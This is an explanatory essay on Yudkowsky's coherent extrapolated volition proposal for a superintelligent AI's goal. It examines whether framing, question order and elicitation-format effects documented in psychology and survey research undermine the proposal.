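# Coherent Extrapolated Volition and the Dependence of Stated Preferences on How the Question Is Framed

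## Coherent extrapolated volition and the objection from framing

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal to give an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and a founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), published it in 2004. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, reasoned better and had matured further together, and it would act where those wishes agree. It would do this instead of obeying people's requests or following a moral code chosen by its programmers.

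Philosophers had for some decades defended similar theories about the good of a single person, called "ideal preference" or "full information" theories. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) places CEV among them. Psychologists had also found that people's answers about what they want change with the wording of the question, the order of the options and how the answer is collected. If the way people are asked what they want partly determines what they want, it is unclear what CEV would extrapolate.

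### Why not write the goal down

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, began with how a directly written goal could go wrong. An AI whose training rewarded it for making humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A list of respectable moral principles would be better but still incomplete. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, he argued, and if programmers copied ten of them into a machine, it would protect those ten and disregard the rest, for instance by taking away people's liberty to keep them from harm.

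The programmers might also hold values that they would later judge mistaken. In a subsequent encyclopaedia article, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky illustrates this with the ancient Greeks. If they had built a superintelligence and written their values into it, they would have included glorious death in combat, and everyone after them would have had to live with that. He suggests that they could have given the machine a question about people instead of a list of answers. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes the plan in much the same way, as building a system that discovers what goals we would, upon reflection, want it to have, rather than programming in a moral theory. Tarleton also acknowledges that parts of the plan remain underspecified.

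### Volition and decision

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in box B. He believes it is in box A and asks for that box, so giving him what he asks for would not help him. His *decision* is for box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky gives several accounts of what went wrong. Fred would have been happier opening B. He would predictably have regretted choosing A. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along and only guessed that it was A. He would have named B if he had known one simple fact, that the diamond was there. These accounts all favor box B in Fred's case, but they may not always agree, since a person might end up content with an option that a better-informed self would have turned down.

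Yudkowsky then considers a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what his volition implies for the code of a "Friendly AI" (Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are good for people). Teaching Fred enough to answer would take years and change him a great deal, and different possible futures of Fred would probably write different AIs. Still, today's Fred has wishes that are relevant. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips.

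Yudkowsky calls the rule for getting from Fred to his volition "the dynamic", though a plainer name is the extrapolation procedure. It takes in what the AI knows about Fred, perhaps a complete readout of his brain, along with other facts such as the contents of the boxes, and produces a claim about what Fred would want. Yudkowsky describes the steps in between only as "something complicated". He admits that the name guarantees nothing, since one could apply it to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. A procedure needs more than the name to count as an extrapolation *of Fred*, and Yudkowsky tries to specify what it needs in his 2004 definition.

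### The clauses of the definition

He gives the definition "in poetic terms", as humanity's wish under a series of conditions, and then takes the conditions one at a time.

The first is that we *knew more*, as in the example of Fred and the diamond. Yudkowsky adds that Fred might refuse to consider that the diamond is in B, refuse to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and yet be indignant when he finds A empty. There is then no clear answer to what Fred wants, and Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition on the point muddled.

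The condition that we *thought faster* covers thinking better as well as thinking for longer. A person might plan to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought would see, and prefer, a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.

The clause *were more the people we wished we were* goes beyond correcting beliefs. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. An inspection of Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve, that his explanation is a rationalisation, and that he himself believes hatred never justifies killing. If he hated less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This gives Fred's moral conviction priority over his hatred, on the ground that he wishes to be someone whom hatred does not move.

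The condition that we *had grown up farther together* requires the procedure to model how people would influence one another, rather than model each person in isolation, because people form their wishes in company. Yudkowsky hopes that this will bring in the social forces that make people kinder. The procedure might also judge some social forces not worth following, and he gives the example of a search for the most appealing trash-talk television. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend theories of this family but single out this condition as especially vulnerable.

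The AI should act where the extrapolation converges and people's wishes support one another. Where humanity's course is not yet predictable, the AI should leave the options open and wait for people to decide.

The remaining conditions apply the procedure to itself. Yudkowsky wants wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so the procedure first determines which of his desires Fred would want it to count, and only then determines what Fred's volition favours. The condition "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

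In the later Arbital article, Yudkowsky names three core ways to improve a single person: knowing more, considering more arguments, and having more self-knowledge together with some added self-control. He remarks that the last raises the question of which parts of a self should control the others.

### Spread, muddle, distance and coherence

An extrapolation can go badly, and Yudkowsky introduced some quantities for describing how. He warned that they were ad hoc.

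*Spread* is unpredictability. A person may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow because the outcome depends on chance, or on facts that nobody knows or can compute. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when the person would not want the banana if she got one but would complain if she did not. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person's present self. At short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At medium distance, it would become obvious to her only after long education and argument, and at long distance she would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks human helpers should keep to short distances, and that a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees should have the final say. He allows the AI to go further, but with more caution as the distance grows.

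*Coherence* is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, provided that those wishes are not muddled or spread and that there is no strong disagreement. Strength counts as well as number, so a determined minority can outweigh a lukewarm majority. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to cause it.

In a remark in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" restricts the AI to acting on whichever parts of people's extrapolated volition are coherent. He is correcting the misunderstanding that the word guarantees anyone's extrapolated volition will be coherent. If the extrapolated volition proves too chaotic, the AI in the 2004 essay leaves the problem pending, calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way instead of guessing.

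### A first procedure that people may replace

Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for determining what system humanity wants, and did not propose it as a permanent government. That system might be a different AI, a legislative procedure or a constitution, and it might involve no extrapolation at all. The first procedure therefore doesn't have to be exactly right, as long as it works well enough to find its replacement.

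He reached this position partly while publishing the essay. Two days after writing it, he declared it obsolete and left the declaration in the text. He said he had conflated CEV as a way of asking what people want with CEV as a "Nice Place to Live", an arrangement under which people might spend their lives. Despite calling the essay obsolete, he kept its central idea, though he allowed that he might scrap it in 2005. He demoted the rules about how much agreement licenses how much action, since they might make it too hard for humanity to throw out the programmers' first attempt.

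Yudkowsky later postponed CEV rather than abandoning it. On Arbital he describes it as the ideal thing to do with an autonomous superintelligence, if its builders are extremely confident that they can aim it at a complicated target. He advises against trying this with a first AI, which should perform limited tasks, but suggests that a project's members could agree in advance to implement CEV with their second. In a note added in 2023 he is more doubtful, writing that it was probably never a good move for unenhanced humans to try implementing CEV, even with a long time to deliberate. People have continued to discuss the idea, and LessWrong lists posts on it from 2008 up to April 2026.

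### The objection in five premises

A surgeon recommending an operation can tell the patient that 90 of every 100 patients survive it, or that 10 of every 100 die. This wording is part of the *frame*, which is any feature of how a choice is presented that doesn't change the options. If the patient would consent on hearing about the survivors but refuse on hearing about the deaths, her answer shows a *framing effect*. Her answer can also depend on the *elicitation format*, which is the form in which the surgeon asks for it, such as a yes or no, a rating from one to ten, or the most the patient would pay. Goldin and Reck, who study automatic enrolment in pension plans, include the default option, the order of presentation and the salience of particular features among the seemingly arbitrary things that choices depend on. They think such effects cast doubt on economists' habit of inferring what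 is good for people from what they choose.

The patient's situation differs from Fred's. Fred was wrong about where the diamond was, and anyone who knew could correct him. The patient may have no factual mistake to correct. She may be able to work out that 90 survivors in 100 means 10 deaths, and still lean one way when the outcome is described in terms of survival and the other way when it is described in terms of deaths.

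From cases like hers one can build an argument against CEV:

1. People's answers about what they want change with the frame.
2. Often no settled preference lies behind those answers.
3. More knowledge and more thought do not reliably remove the dependence on the frame.
4. Every rule for choosing among the conflicting answers needs a value judgement that the answers do not supply.
5. Combining the answers of many people does not cancel the effect.

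*Conclusion:* whoever designs the extrapolation procedure would fix part of CEV's output.

On its own, the first premise shows only that asking people is an unreliable way to learn what they want. CEV's defenders can accept this, since the proposal starts from the idea that Fred asks for the wrong box. The second premise is more serious. If the patient has a settled preference, one of her two answers is a mistake, and a good enough procedure could in principle find out which. But if she has none, the procedure has nothing to find. CEV's remedy is that she might still form a preference, and the same one under either description, once she had learned and thought enough. The third premise rules this out. If it is wrong about most people on most matters, the objection loses nearly all its force, even if their survey answers vary with the framing.

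Premise 4 concerns the designers, who must choose whether a procedure for determining what the patient wants will prefer one of her answers, average them, or set them both aside. Premise 5 is that asking more people does not necessarily remove the effect of framing. If every surgeon in the country talks about survivors, the consent of a million patients depends on that wording no less than the consent of one. Random errors, by contrast, tend to cancel in a large crowd.

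The conclusion applies to only part of the output, since the argument is compatible with people having some stable wishes. Fred's aversion to a solar system of paperclips, for example, would presumably survive any amount of rewording. The difficulty arises even for one person alone, so it is distinct from the more familiar complaint that people disagree with one another.

Yudkowsky concedes something close to the conclusion. In the 2004 essay he grants that "the programmers' choices will make huge differences" whether the programmers like it or not. He thinks this tolerable so long as they do not use their position to impose their own values. But he also lists avoiding hijacking the destiny of humankind among the purposes of CEV, and he holds that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. So it matters which questions the designer's choices affect. CEV loses little if they affect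 only small ones, but a designer whose choice of procedure settled how much risk humanity should run, or whether it should grant rights to animals, would have the larger vote that Yudkowsky wanted to deny.

### The reply that CEV is not a survey

A defender of CEV can reply that framing effects appear when people answer questions, and CEV would not ask any. Yudkowsky envisioned it working from a detailed model of each person's mind. He explains that it should approximate what would happen if one inserted new knowledge into a person's mind, had her sit and think for a year, and looked at her opinions after she had spent fifty years growing up. The output would be a range of possibilities rather than a single answer. It could also be that humanity does not want anything coherent, and in that case he forbids forcing a confident answer. On this view, framing experiments show a weakness of questionnaires,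 which is one more reason not to build an AI that relies on them.

Muehlhauser and Helm give the reply a basis in neuroscience. They accept that people make inconsistent choices, including choices that depend on how the options are framed, but they point out that the brain has more than one system for assigning value. A "model-free" system repeats whatever worked before, even in situations that hardly resemble the earlier one, while a "model-based" system deliberates and pursues goals. Inconsistent behaviour might come from competition between the two, even if the model-based system contains something like a "hidden" utility function, a consistent scale of how much the person values each outcome. Researchers might then be able to extract that function directly from the brain, which economists had failed to do from behaviour.

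Muehlhauser and Helm offer this as a possibility, but their own survey of the evidence gives a reason for caution. They report that the brain usually appears to encode value relative to a changing reference point, such as where a person's attention currently rests or what she perceives herself to own. These shifts occur in the valuation itself, before anyone asks her what she prefers. A second difficulty is that they would rely on the model-based system because it is the one that we would "reflectively endorse". That may be sensible, but it is a judgement about which part of the brain represents the person's values, and a brain scan cannot supply that judgement. They raise the general question themselves: "Which value extrapolation algorithm should be used, and why?"

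The reply defeats any argument that goes straight from survey results to the failure of CEV. The objector must first show that the dependence lies in the mind and not just in how people report their preferences. A perfect model of the patient would predict that she consents after the sentence about survivors and refuses after the sentence about deaths. Both predictions would be correct, and on the objector's account nothing else in the model would mark either answer as her wish. If the model did reveal a stable aim that one of the answers did not serve, as Fred's request did not serve his desire for the diamond, the objection would fail in her case.

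The objection also requires that the dependence survive the improvements CEV imagines, or that those improvements reintroduce it. They might reintroduce it, because new knowledge has to reach a mind in some order and with some emphasis, and a year of reflection has to start somewhere. Yudkowsky's test for a short-distance volition is whether the person would agree once someone explained it, but the test doesn't specify how to explain it. He encounters this problem himself on Arbital, where he considers a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help, he suggests, is to work out what this person would ask for after learning about preference reversals and their own circular preferences. If the result "varies wildly" with the way these are explained, he would use another method, such as serving the slice the person would pick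 from all three at once, serving the one that would give the most enjoyment as measured in the brain, or simply letting the person choose and making sure that nothing is poisonous. Any of these methods will do for pizza, but they can lead to different slices, and Yudkowsky gives no rule for choosing between them.

A defender could also let CEV abstain whenever a wish depends on the frame, treating the wish as spread or muddle. This would limit the harm considerably. The objector would then have to show either that frame-dependence affects questions on which so powerful an AI could not avoid taking a side, or that abstaining also requires a decision by the designer. The second looks easier to argue, because the procedure can't measure spread without knowing how likely each answer is. For tomorrow's banana, facts about the world determine the odds. No such odds exist for whether an imaginary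 patient, reflecting for an imaginary year, would hear first about the survivors or about the deaths, so the designer would have to choose them.

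## How wording, order and format change what people say they want

Premise 1 of the objection is that people's answers about what they want change with how the question is framed. Researchers test this by asking one question in two ways and comparing the answers. The comparison is informative only if both versions mean the same thing, and critics have disputed that for several well-known experiments.

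### Two kinds of invariance

In theories of rational choice, equivalent ways of asking a question should produce the same preference. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call this principle invariance and consider it so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it. Later work divides invariance into two principles.

*Description invariance* means that a person should choose the same option however the set of options is worded. *Procedure invariance* means that a person should rank options the same way whatever format is used to elicit the ranking. For example, someone who chooses option x over option y should also put a higher price on x.

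Both definitions depend on a standard for when two descriptions are equivalent, and Tversky and Kahneman offer two. Two descriptions are equivalent under the first if the decision maker would, on reflection, regard them as describing the same problem, and under the second if their difference in form does not affect the actual outcomes. The standards conflict when someone accepts that two descriptions lead to exactly the same outcomes but still thinks, on reflection, that they pose different problems. If her choice changes with the description, she is not being inconsistent by the first standard. Most experimenters use the second because they can check outcomes without asking anyone, but there is more reason to use the first in a procedure that claims to extrapolate what a particular person wants.

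Question order doesn't fit either definition neatly, because moving a question changes neither its words nor its format. *Framing* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2016), a review for policy analysts, follows the psychologist Anton Kühberger in distinguishing a strict sense of framing, which covers only redescription, from a loose sense that includes other features of the situation. Order effects are framing effects in the loose sense.

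### Wording

The best-known test of description invariance is a problem about an epidemic. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, told students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72%.

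A separate group of 155 people read the same story with the programmes described by deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. This time only 22% chose the certain option, though it was the same in both versions, because if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

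If the two groups were alike to begin with, at least half of the students would have chosen differently with the other version. The true share could be higher, because switches in opposite directions cancel out when separate groups are compared.

The subtraction works only if "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that most people read it as "at least 200". On that reading, 200 or more people are saved under one certain option and 400 or more die under the other, so it makes sense to prefer the first. When Mandel wrote the numbers as exact, the effect vanished. Much of the result of the most famous framing experiment may therefore come from this ambiguity.

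The objection applies less easily to a study of lung cancer treatments by McNeil and colleagues, which Tversky and Kahneman describe in their 1986 article, because a count of what happened to 100 patients is hard to read as a minimum. Some participants read survival statistics for surgery and radiation. Of 100 people who had surgery, 90 lived through the operation and recovery, 68 were alive after one year and 34 after five. For radiation the figures were 100, 77 and 22. Other participants read the same statistics as deaths, with 10 of every 100 people dying during surgery or recovery and none during radiation treatment. The share who favoured radiation rose from 18% of 247 people in the survival version to 44% of 336 in the mortality version, and the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients. A majority preferred surgery in both versions.

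In another problem from the 1981 article, the equivalence is a matter of arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and otherwise nothing;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and otherwise nothing.

Most people, 73%, took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Only 3% did the opposite. Combined, the popular choices give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The unpopular choices give a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, which is better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the two totals, all 86 chose the better one. They report that people who meet these problems are very surprised to learn what their two reasonable choices add up to. It seems fair to infer that people accept the equivalence, so this result is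 a failure of invariance by either standard. One of the two answers is also plainly a mistake, like Fred's request for box A.

Effects of this kind persisted when real money was at stake. In one study, Tversky and Kahneman told participants that one in ten of them would play for cash. Some chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and 42% took the $30. Others faced a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. Before it began, they had to choose between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $45 if they reached the second stage. A quarter of 80% is 20%, so the overall odds and prizes were the same as in the first choice, but 74% now took the $30, because the two-stage description made it look certain.

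### Choosing and pricing

Procedure invariance fails just as systematically. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) constructed pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff, one safe and the other a long shot. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2, for an average payoff of $3.94.

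In the main experiment, which used only hypothetical bets, 173 male undergraduates first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again, one at a time. They imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

The two formats should agree because a person's lowest selling price for a bet is the sum she finds exactly as good as the bet. Suppose she prefers the safe bet to the long shot but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. Then she likes the safe bet more than the long shot, the long shot as much as $6, $6 more than $4, and $4 as much as the safe bet. Her preferences are circular, like those of Yudkowsky's diner choosing among onions, pineapple and mushrooms.

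Most of the students chose safe bets and then put a higher price on the long shots they had turned down. They chose the safe bet about half the time, but they priced the long shot higher in 88% of cases. For 127 students (73%), the reversal happened every time they chose the safe bet. Carelessness would have produced reversals in both directions, but 83% of the students never chose a long shot and then priced the safe bet higher. The students also didn't find the bets in these pairs equally good, since they rated their preferences just as strong in the pairs where they reversed as in the others.

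Prices also depend on whether people are asked to sell or to buy. In a second experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked students for the most they would pay to play each bet. Selling prices for long shots had been $3.56 above the bets' average payoff, but buying prices were 4 cents below it. When students chose the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher about 83% of the time with selling prices and about 51% of the time with buying prices. A last experiment used real winnings and a roulette wheel. The 14 participants answered everything three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to change any that did not reflect their true feelings. When they chose the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher a little over half the time, although 14 people is a very small sample.

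Economists had reason to be suspicious of the result, because much of their work depends on inferring preferences from choices. Grether and Plott (1979) openly set out to discredit it in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. They listed ways the experiments might have gone wrong, such as weak incentives, confusion about how to bargain, and suspicion of the experimenters because they were psychologists. They designed new experiments to remove these problems, but the reversals remained. When people chose the safe bet, the share of cases in which they priced it below the other bet rose from 56% to 70% with real payments. Some economists have since questioned this measure because it depends on how often people choose the safe bet, so it is safer to conclude that payment failed to remove the reversals than that it strengthened them.

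According to Collins and James (2015), the phenomenon persisted despite Grether and Plott's changes of method, but Cox and Grether made it less frequent in 1996.

Choosing between bets and pricing them may not be equivalent ways to elicit a preference, for a technical reason. To obtain honest prices, experimenters commonly have a random device make an offer for the bet. If the offer is at least as high as the participant's stated price, she sells the bet for the amount of the offer. Otherwise she plays it. Her best policy is supposed to be to state exactly what the bet is worth to her. Karni and Safra (1987), in *"Preference Reversal" and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, showed that this is guaranteed only for people who obey expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average value of their outcomes. Someone with settled preferences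 of another kind might truthfully choose the safe bet and still state a higher price for the long shot. Their argument does not apply to the versions in which students only imagined a selling price, but it makes the paid experiments less decisive than they look.

The pattern extends beyond students and gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found it among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, who presumably had some experience with betting. Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, compared improvements in consumer goods with improvements in air quality. People valued the consumer goods relatively highly when they stated how much they would pay for each improvement. They favored cleaner air more when they chose between the two, although one of the choice questions was which improvement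 they would pay more for. A government measuring how much its citizens care about air pollution could therefore get a different answer by changing the question format.

### Question order

Survey researchers have long documented such problems. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, review how answers vary with the wording, form and placement of questions, including whether a question offers a middle alternative and how it orders the options.

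A classic example of the effect of question order comes from the early Cold War. Hyman and Sheatsley (1950), in *The Current Status of American Public Opinion*, reported a survey that asked Americans whether the United States should let communist newspaper reporters come in and send home the news as they saw it, and whether a communist country such as Russia should let American reporters do the same. Half of the respondents heard the question about communist reporters first, and the other half heard it second. Schuman and Presser (1981), in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, repeated the experiment three decades later. The percentages are the shares of respondents who said yes.

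| Survey and question | Communist reporters asked about first | American reporters asked about first |
|---|---|---|
| Hyman and Sheatsley: admit communist reporters | 36% | 73% |
| Hyman and Sheatsley: admit American reporters | 66% | 90% |
| Schuman and Presser: admit communist reporters | 55% | 75% |
| Schuman and Presser: admit American reporters | 64% | 82% |

In the original survey, a minority supported admitting communist reporters when the two questions were asked in one order, but nearly three-quarters did when the order was reversed. By the time of the replication, opinion had softened and the gap had shrunk from 37 percentage points to 20, but question order still shifted the answers to both questions in the same direction as before.

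Each question used the same words in both orders, but an earlier question can bring a consideration to mind. A respondent who has just claimed a right for American reporters may notice that fairness requires the same for Russian ones. The fall in support for admitting American reporters occurred only among people who had just refused to admit the communist ones, which fits this account. Such a respondent is therefore not obviously inconsistent, because the first question may have given her a reason to answer differently. Her answer still depends on which question the interviewer asked first.

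*Order Effects in Eliciting Preferences* (Kopsacheilis and Goerg, 2023), a discussion paper from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics, tests order and format together. It studies the two usual ways of measuring how patient, generous and willing to take risks people are. In one, people make choices about money, here between a lottery and various sure sums, between 100 units today and a larger sum in a year, and between keeping money and giving it to charity. In the other, people rate themselves from 0 to 10, for instance on how willing they are to share. Kopsacheilis and Goerg recruited 1,000 people online for each of three studies and randomized whether the task or the self-rating came first.

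In the first study, where the money was imaginary, people who rated themselves before doing the tasks behaved more patiently and generously in them. On a scale from 0 to 1, patience rose from 0.42 to 0.48 and giving from 0.06 to 0.10. Self-ratings were also higher when they came first, with generosity at 0.71 compared with 0.54 when rated after the task. Willingness to take risks hardly changed on either measure.

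The second study used real money for one participant in twenty. Patience in the task no longer depended clearly on the order, but charitable giving still did. People who had first rated their own generosity gave £3.93 out of £10 on average, compared with £3.18 from those who had not. Since real money was at stake, this difference is hard to dismiss as talk without consequences. Self-ratings of patience and generosity still depended on the order, and the rating for risk now showed a small difference too.

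The self-ratings and the money tasks do not always measure the same preference. Kopsacheilis and Goerg point out that someone can call herself extremely altruistic and consistently think that giving 1% of her money lives up to it. A question about taking risks "in general" may also make one person think of investments and another of her health. In the third study, which worded the self-ratings in financial terms, order no longer significantly affected how closely the two measures of patience agreed. Some apparent conflicts between formats are therefore differences of subject. The order comparison avoids this problem because the question stays the same and only its position changes.

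### One option at a time or side by side

People's preferences can also change depending on whether they see an option on its own or next to an alternative. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, $27 against $19. Among people who saw only one, the smaller dictionary drew higher offers, $24 against $20.

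The dictionaries were the same throughout, and so was the format, since everyone named a price, but the two groups had different information. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, and only those who saw both books could compare. Fred's ignorance about the diamond is a fair parallel, and the condition that we "knew more" would presumably favour the larger dictionary.

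Another of Hsee's experiments, in *Less Is Better* (1998), is harder to explain this way. One set of dishes had 24 pieces, all intact. A larger set had the same 24 plus 16 more, of which 7 were intact and 9 broken. When people saw both sets together, they offered slightly more for the larger one, $32 against $30. When they saw only one set, they offered $23 for the larger and $33 for the smaller. People looking at the larger set could count its intact pieces without any help, but the broken pieces seem to have affected their offers more than the extra intact ones.

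Whether comparison or separate judgement is the better guide depends on the case. Comparing the dishes reveals an error. In other cases, comparison may draw attention to a difference that no one would notice or care about when living with just one of the options, and then the separate judgement would better predict her satisfaction.

### How large the effects are and where they appear

The main framing results have held up when other laboratories repeated them, unlike many psychology findings from this period. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, gave the disease problem to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. They found the effect at about half its original size, 0.60 standard deviations instead of 1.13. An effect of 0.60 is roughly equivalent to 62% choosing the certain option under one description and 38% under the other.

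Hsee found that people judged the giver of a $45 scarf more generous than the giver of a $55 coat, because the scarf was expensive for a scarf and the coat was cheap for a coat. In a second project, *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein and colleagues repeated the study with over 7,000 people. The difference in judged generosity was 0.78 standard deviations, slightly larger than Hsee had found.

The average effect across the whole literature is smaller. In a 1998 meta-analysis of 136 reports and 230 effects, Kühberger found that framing had a small to moderate overall effect on risky choices. Grüne-Yanoff warns against relying on this average because the experiments differ in whether one option is risk-free, whether people choose or rank, and whether they compare the same person's answers or those of different groups. They also cover different subjects, from medicine to gambling. Kühberger himself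 thought the results too varied to speak of "the framing effect".

Selective publication inflates such averages as well. McDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Valence Framing Effects on Moral Judgments*, combined 146 experiments, with nearly 50,000 participants in total, on moral questions described in positive or negative terms. In experiments where separate groups saw the two descriptions, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.22 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish studies that find an effect.

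Researchers also choose questions on which they expect an effect. In the disease problem both programmes save 200 lives on average, and Lichtenstein and Slovic matched the average payoffs of their bets. A small influence can change a choice between options so evenly matched. When one option was visibly better, as with the summed gambles, all 86 people took it. Schuman and Presser provide rare evidence from questions that nobody had picked for the purpose. In a 1971 survey of Detroit, 113 attitude questions happened to follow experiments with the order or wording of earlier questions. The answers differed significantly on eight. Chance alone would have produced about six, and Schuman and Presser judged that perhaps three of the eight were real.

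In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2016) estimated from published experiments that, on average, about 80% of moral judgements would stay the same if someone described the case differently. The true figure could be lower, because many of these experiments compare separate groups and can miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out. But the experiments concentrate on hard dilemmas, and everyday convictions, such as the wrongness of killing for fun, are probably far more stable than the average.

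Premise 1 is therefore true of only some wishes. It is well supported for trade-offs between risks that are nearly equal in value, for prices people put on things they seldom buy, for how much to give to charity, and for policy questions that a neighbouring question can connect to a principle of fairness. There is little evidence for it when one option is obviously better, or for most of the opinions people give in ordinary surveys. But some of the affected questions are important, including how much certainty to give up for a chance of saving more lives and how much clean air is worth compared with consumer goods. An AI acting for humanity would have to deal with both.

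## Whether a settled preference lies behind the answers

Premise 2 of the objection is that people often have no settled preference behind their answers. A changed answer does not prove this, because researchers have explained unstable answers in four ways, and only two of them support the premise.

### Four accounts of an unstable answer

The most reassuring explanation is that people have settled preferences and report them with error. A respondent may misread a question, click the wrong button, or struggle to place her opinion on a scale. The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions caused much of the instability in American opinion surveys.

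Achen was replying to Philip Converse, who had proposed in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that many respondents have no opinion to report. Converse studied Americans who had answered the same political questions several times over four years. One question asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The answers to it looked as if a minority held a fixed view and everyone else chose at random. Political scientists call such random answers non-attitudes.

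People may also form a preference as they answer. Paul Slovic, who with Sarah Lichtenstein ran the early experiments on bets, defended this view in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). When people price a bet, they start from the amount they could win, but when they choose between two bets, they give more weight to the odds, so the two methods can produce different rankings. On this view, people bring memories, fears and principles to the question but have no ranking until they answer.

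Charles Plott, one of the economists who had set out to discredit preference reversals, proposed in 1996 that people may have consistent preferences they have yet to discover. On his account, people respond impulsively to unfamiliar choices, and their answers settle as they gain practice and see the results. A reader commenting on Stuart Armstrong's *Defining the ways human values are messy* (2018) similarly suggested that someone who could live for a while in the world where she chose A, and then in the world where she chose B, would end up with a more certain preference that was harder to manipulate.

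| Account | Same question again | Different frame | What an AI could extrapolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled preference, reported with error | Answers scatter around a fixed centre | No shift, unless the frame biases the report | The preference itself |
| Non-attitude | Answers vary as if by coin toss | Any cue may tip the answer | Nothing on this question, though perhaps broader values that bear on it |
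| Constructed preference | Similar answers in similar circumstances | A systematic shift | The ingredients, and the person's way of combining them |
| Preference still to discover | Answers vary at first and then settle | The shift shrinks with experience | The preference the person would arrive at |

Premise 2 needs non-attitudes or constructed preferences. If Plott is right, CEV's condition that we "knew more" is close to the correct remedy.

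The error account has trouble explaining framing effects. Random errors cancel out if a person answers often enough, but the shift between a survival description and a mortality description does not. If a patient answered each version a hundred times, her average for each would be very precise, but the two averages would still differ. A defender of the error account must add that at least one of the descriptions biases her report, and say which.

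### Asking the same question again

The political scientists Libby Jenke and Gary King argue in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (2026) that neither bad questions nor absent opinions explain most of the instability. They report 53 surveys in which people chose between two options, usually hypothetical political candidates, and were given the same choice again a few questions later. On average, 23% changed their answer, whereas random answers would have given 50%. Respondents seem not to have noticed the repetition, since none of the 9,472 people in an earlier experiment with the same design mentioned it. Jenke and King estimate from a 1948 survey that between 11% and 33% of voters changed their reported choice within a month, so decades of improvement in survey methods have made little visible difference.

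Jenke and King replaced four questions from a national election survey with clearer versions, and the share of people who switched did not change significantly on any of them. In another set of experiments, they removed the uncertainty about what the person wanted. They told participants, for example, that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better one for them and for the country, and nothing else about either candidate. Anyone trying to elect the better candidate should vote for A every time. Across eight such surveys, about half of the participants did not do so consistently. Many people seem to match their votes to the odds, choosing A roughly three times in four, although this makes them wrong more often. Jenke and King conclude that human choice has a random component that better questions would not remove.

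This is a problem for anyone who relies on a single answer, but less so for CEV, because a person who picks her favourite most of the time still has a favourite. If she picks one option with probability *p* on each occasion, her chance of giving different answers on two occasions is 2*p*(1 − *p*). If everyone were equally unsteady, a switching rate of 23% would mean that each person gave her usual answer about 87% of the time. But the rate would also be 23% if 46% of people answered at random, with even odds, and the other 54% never changed their answers, as in Converse's account. Two answers per person are not enough to distinguish between these populations.

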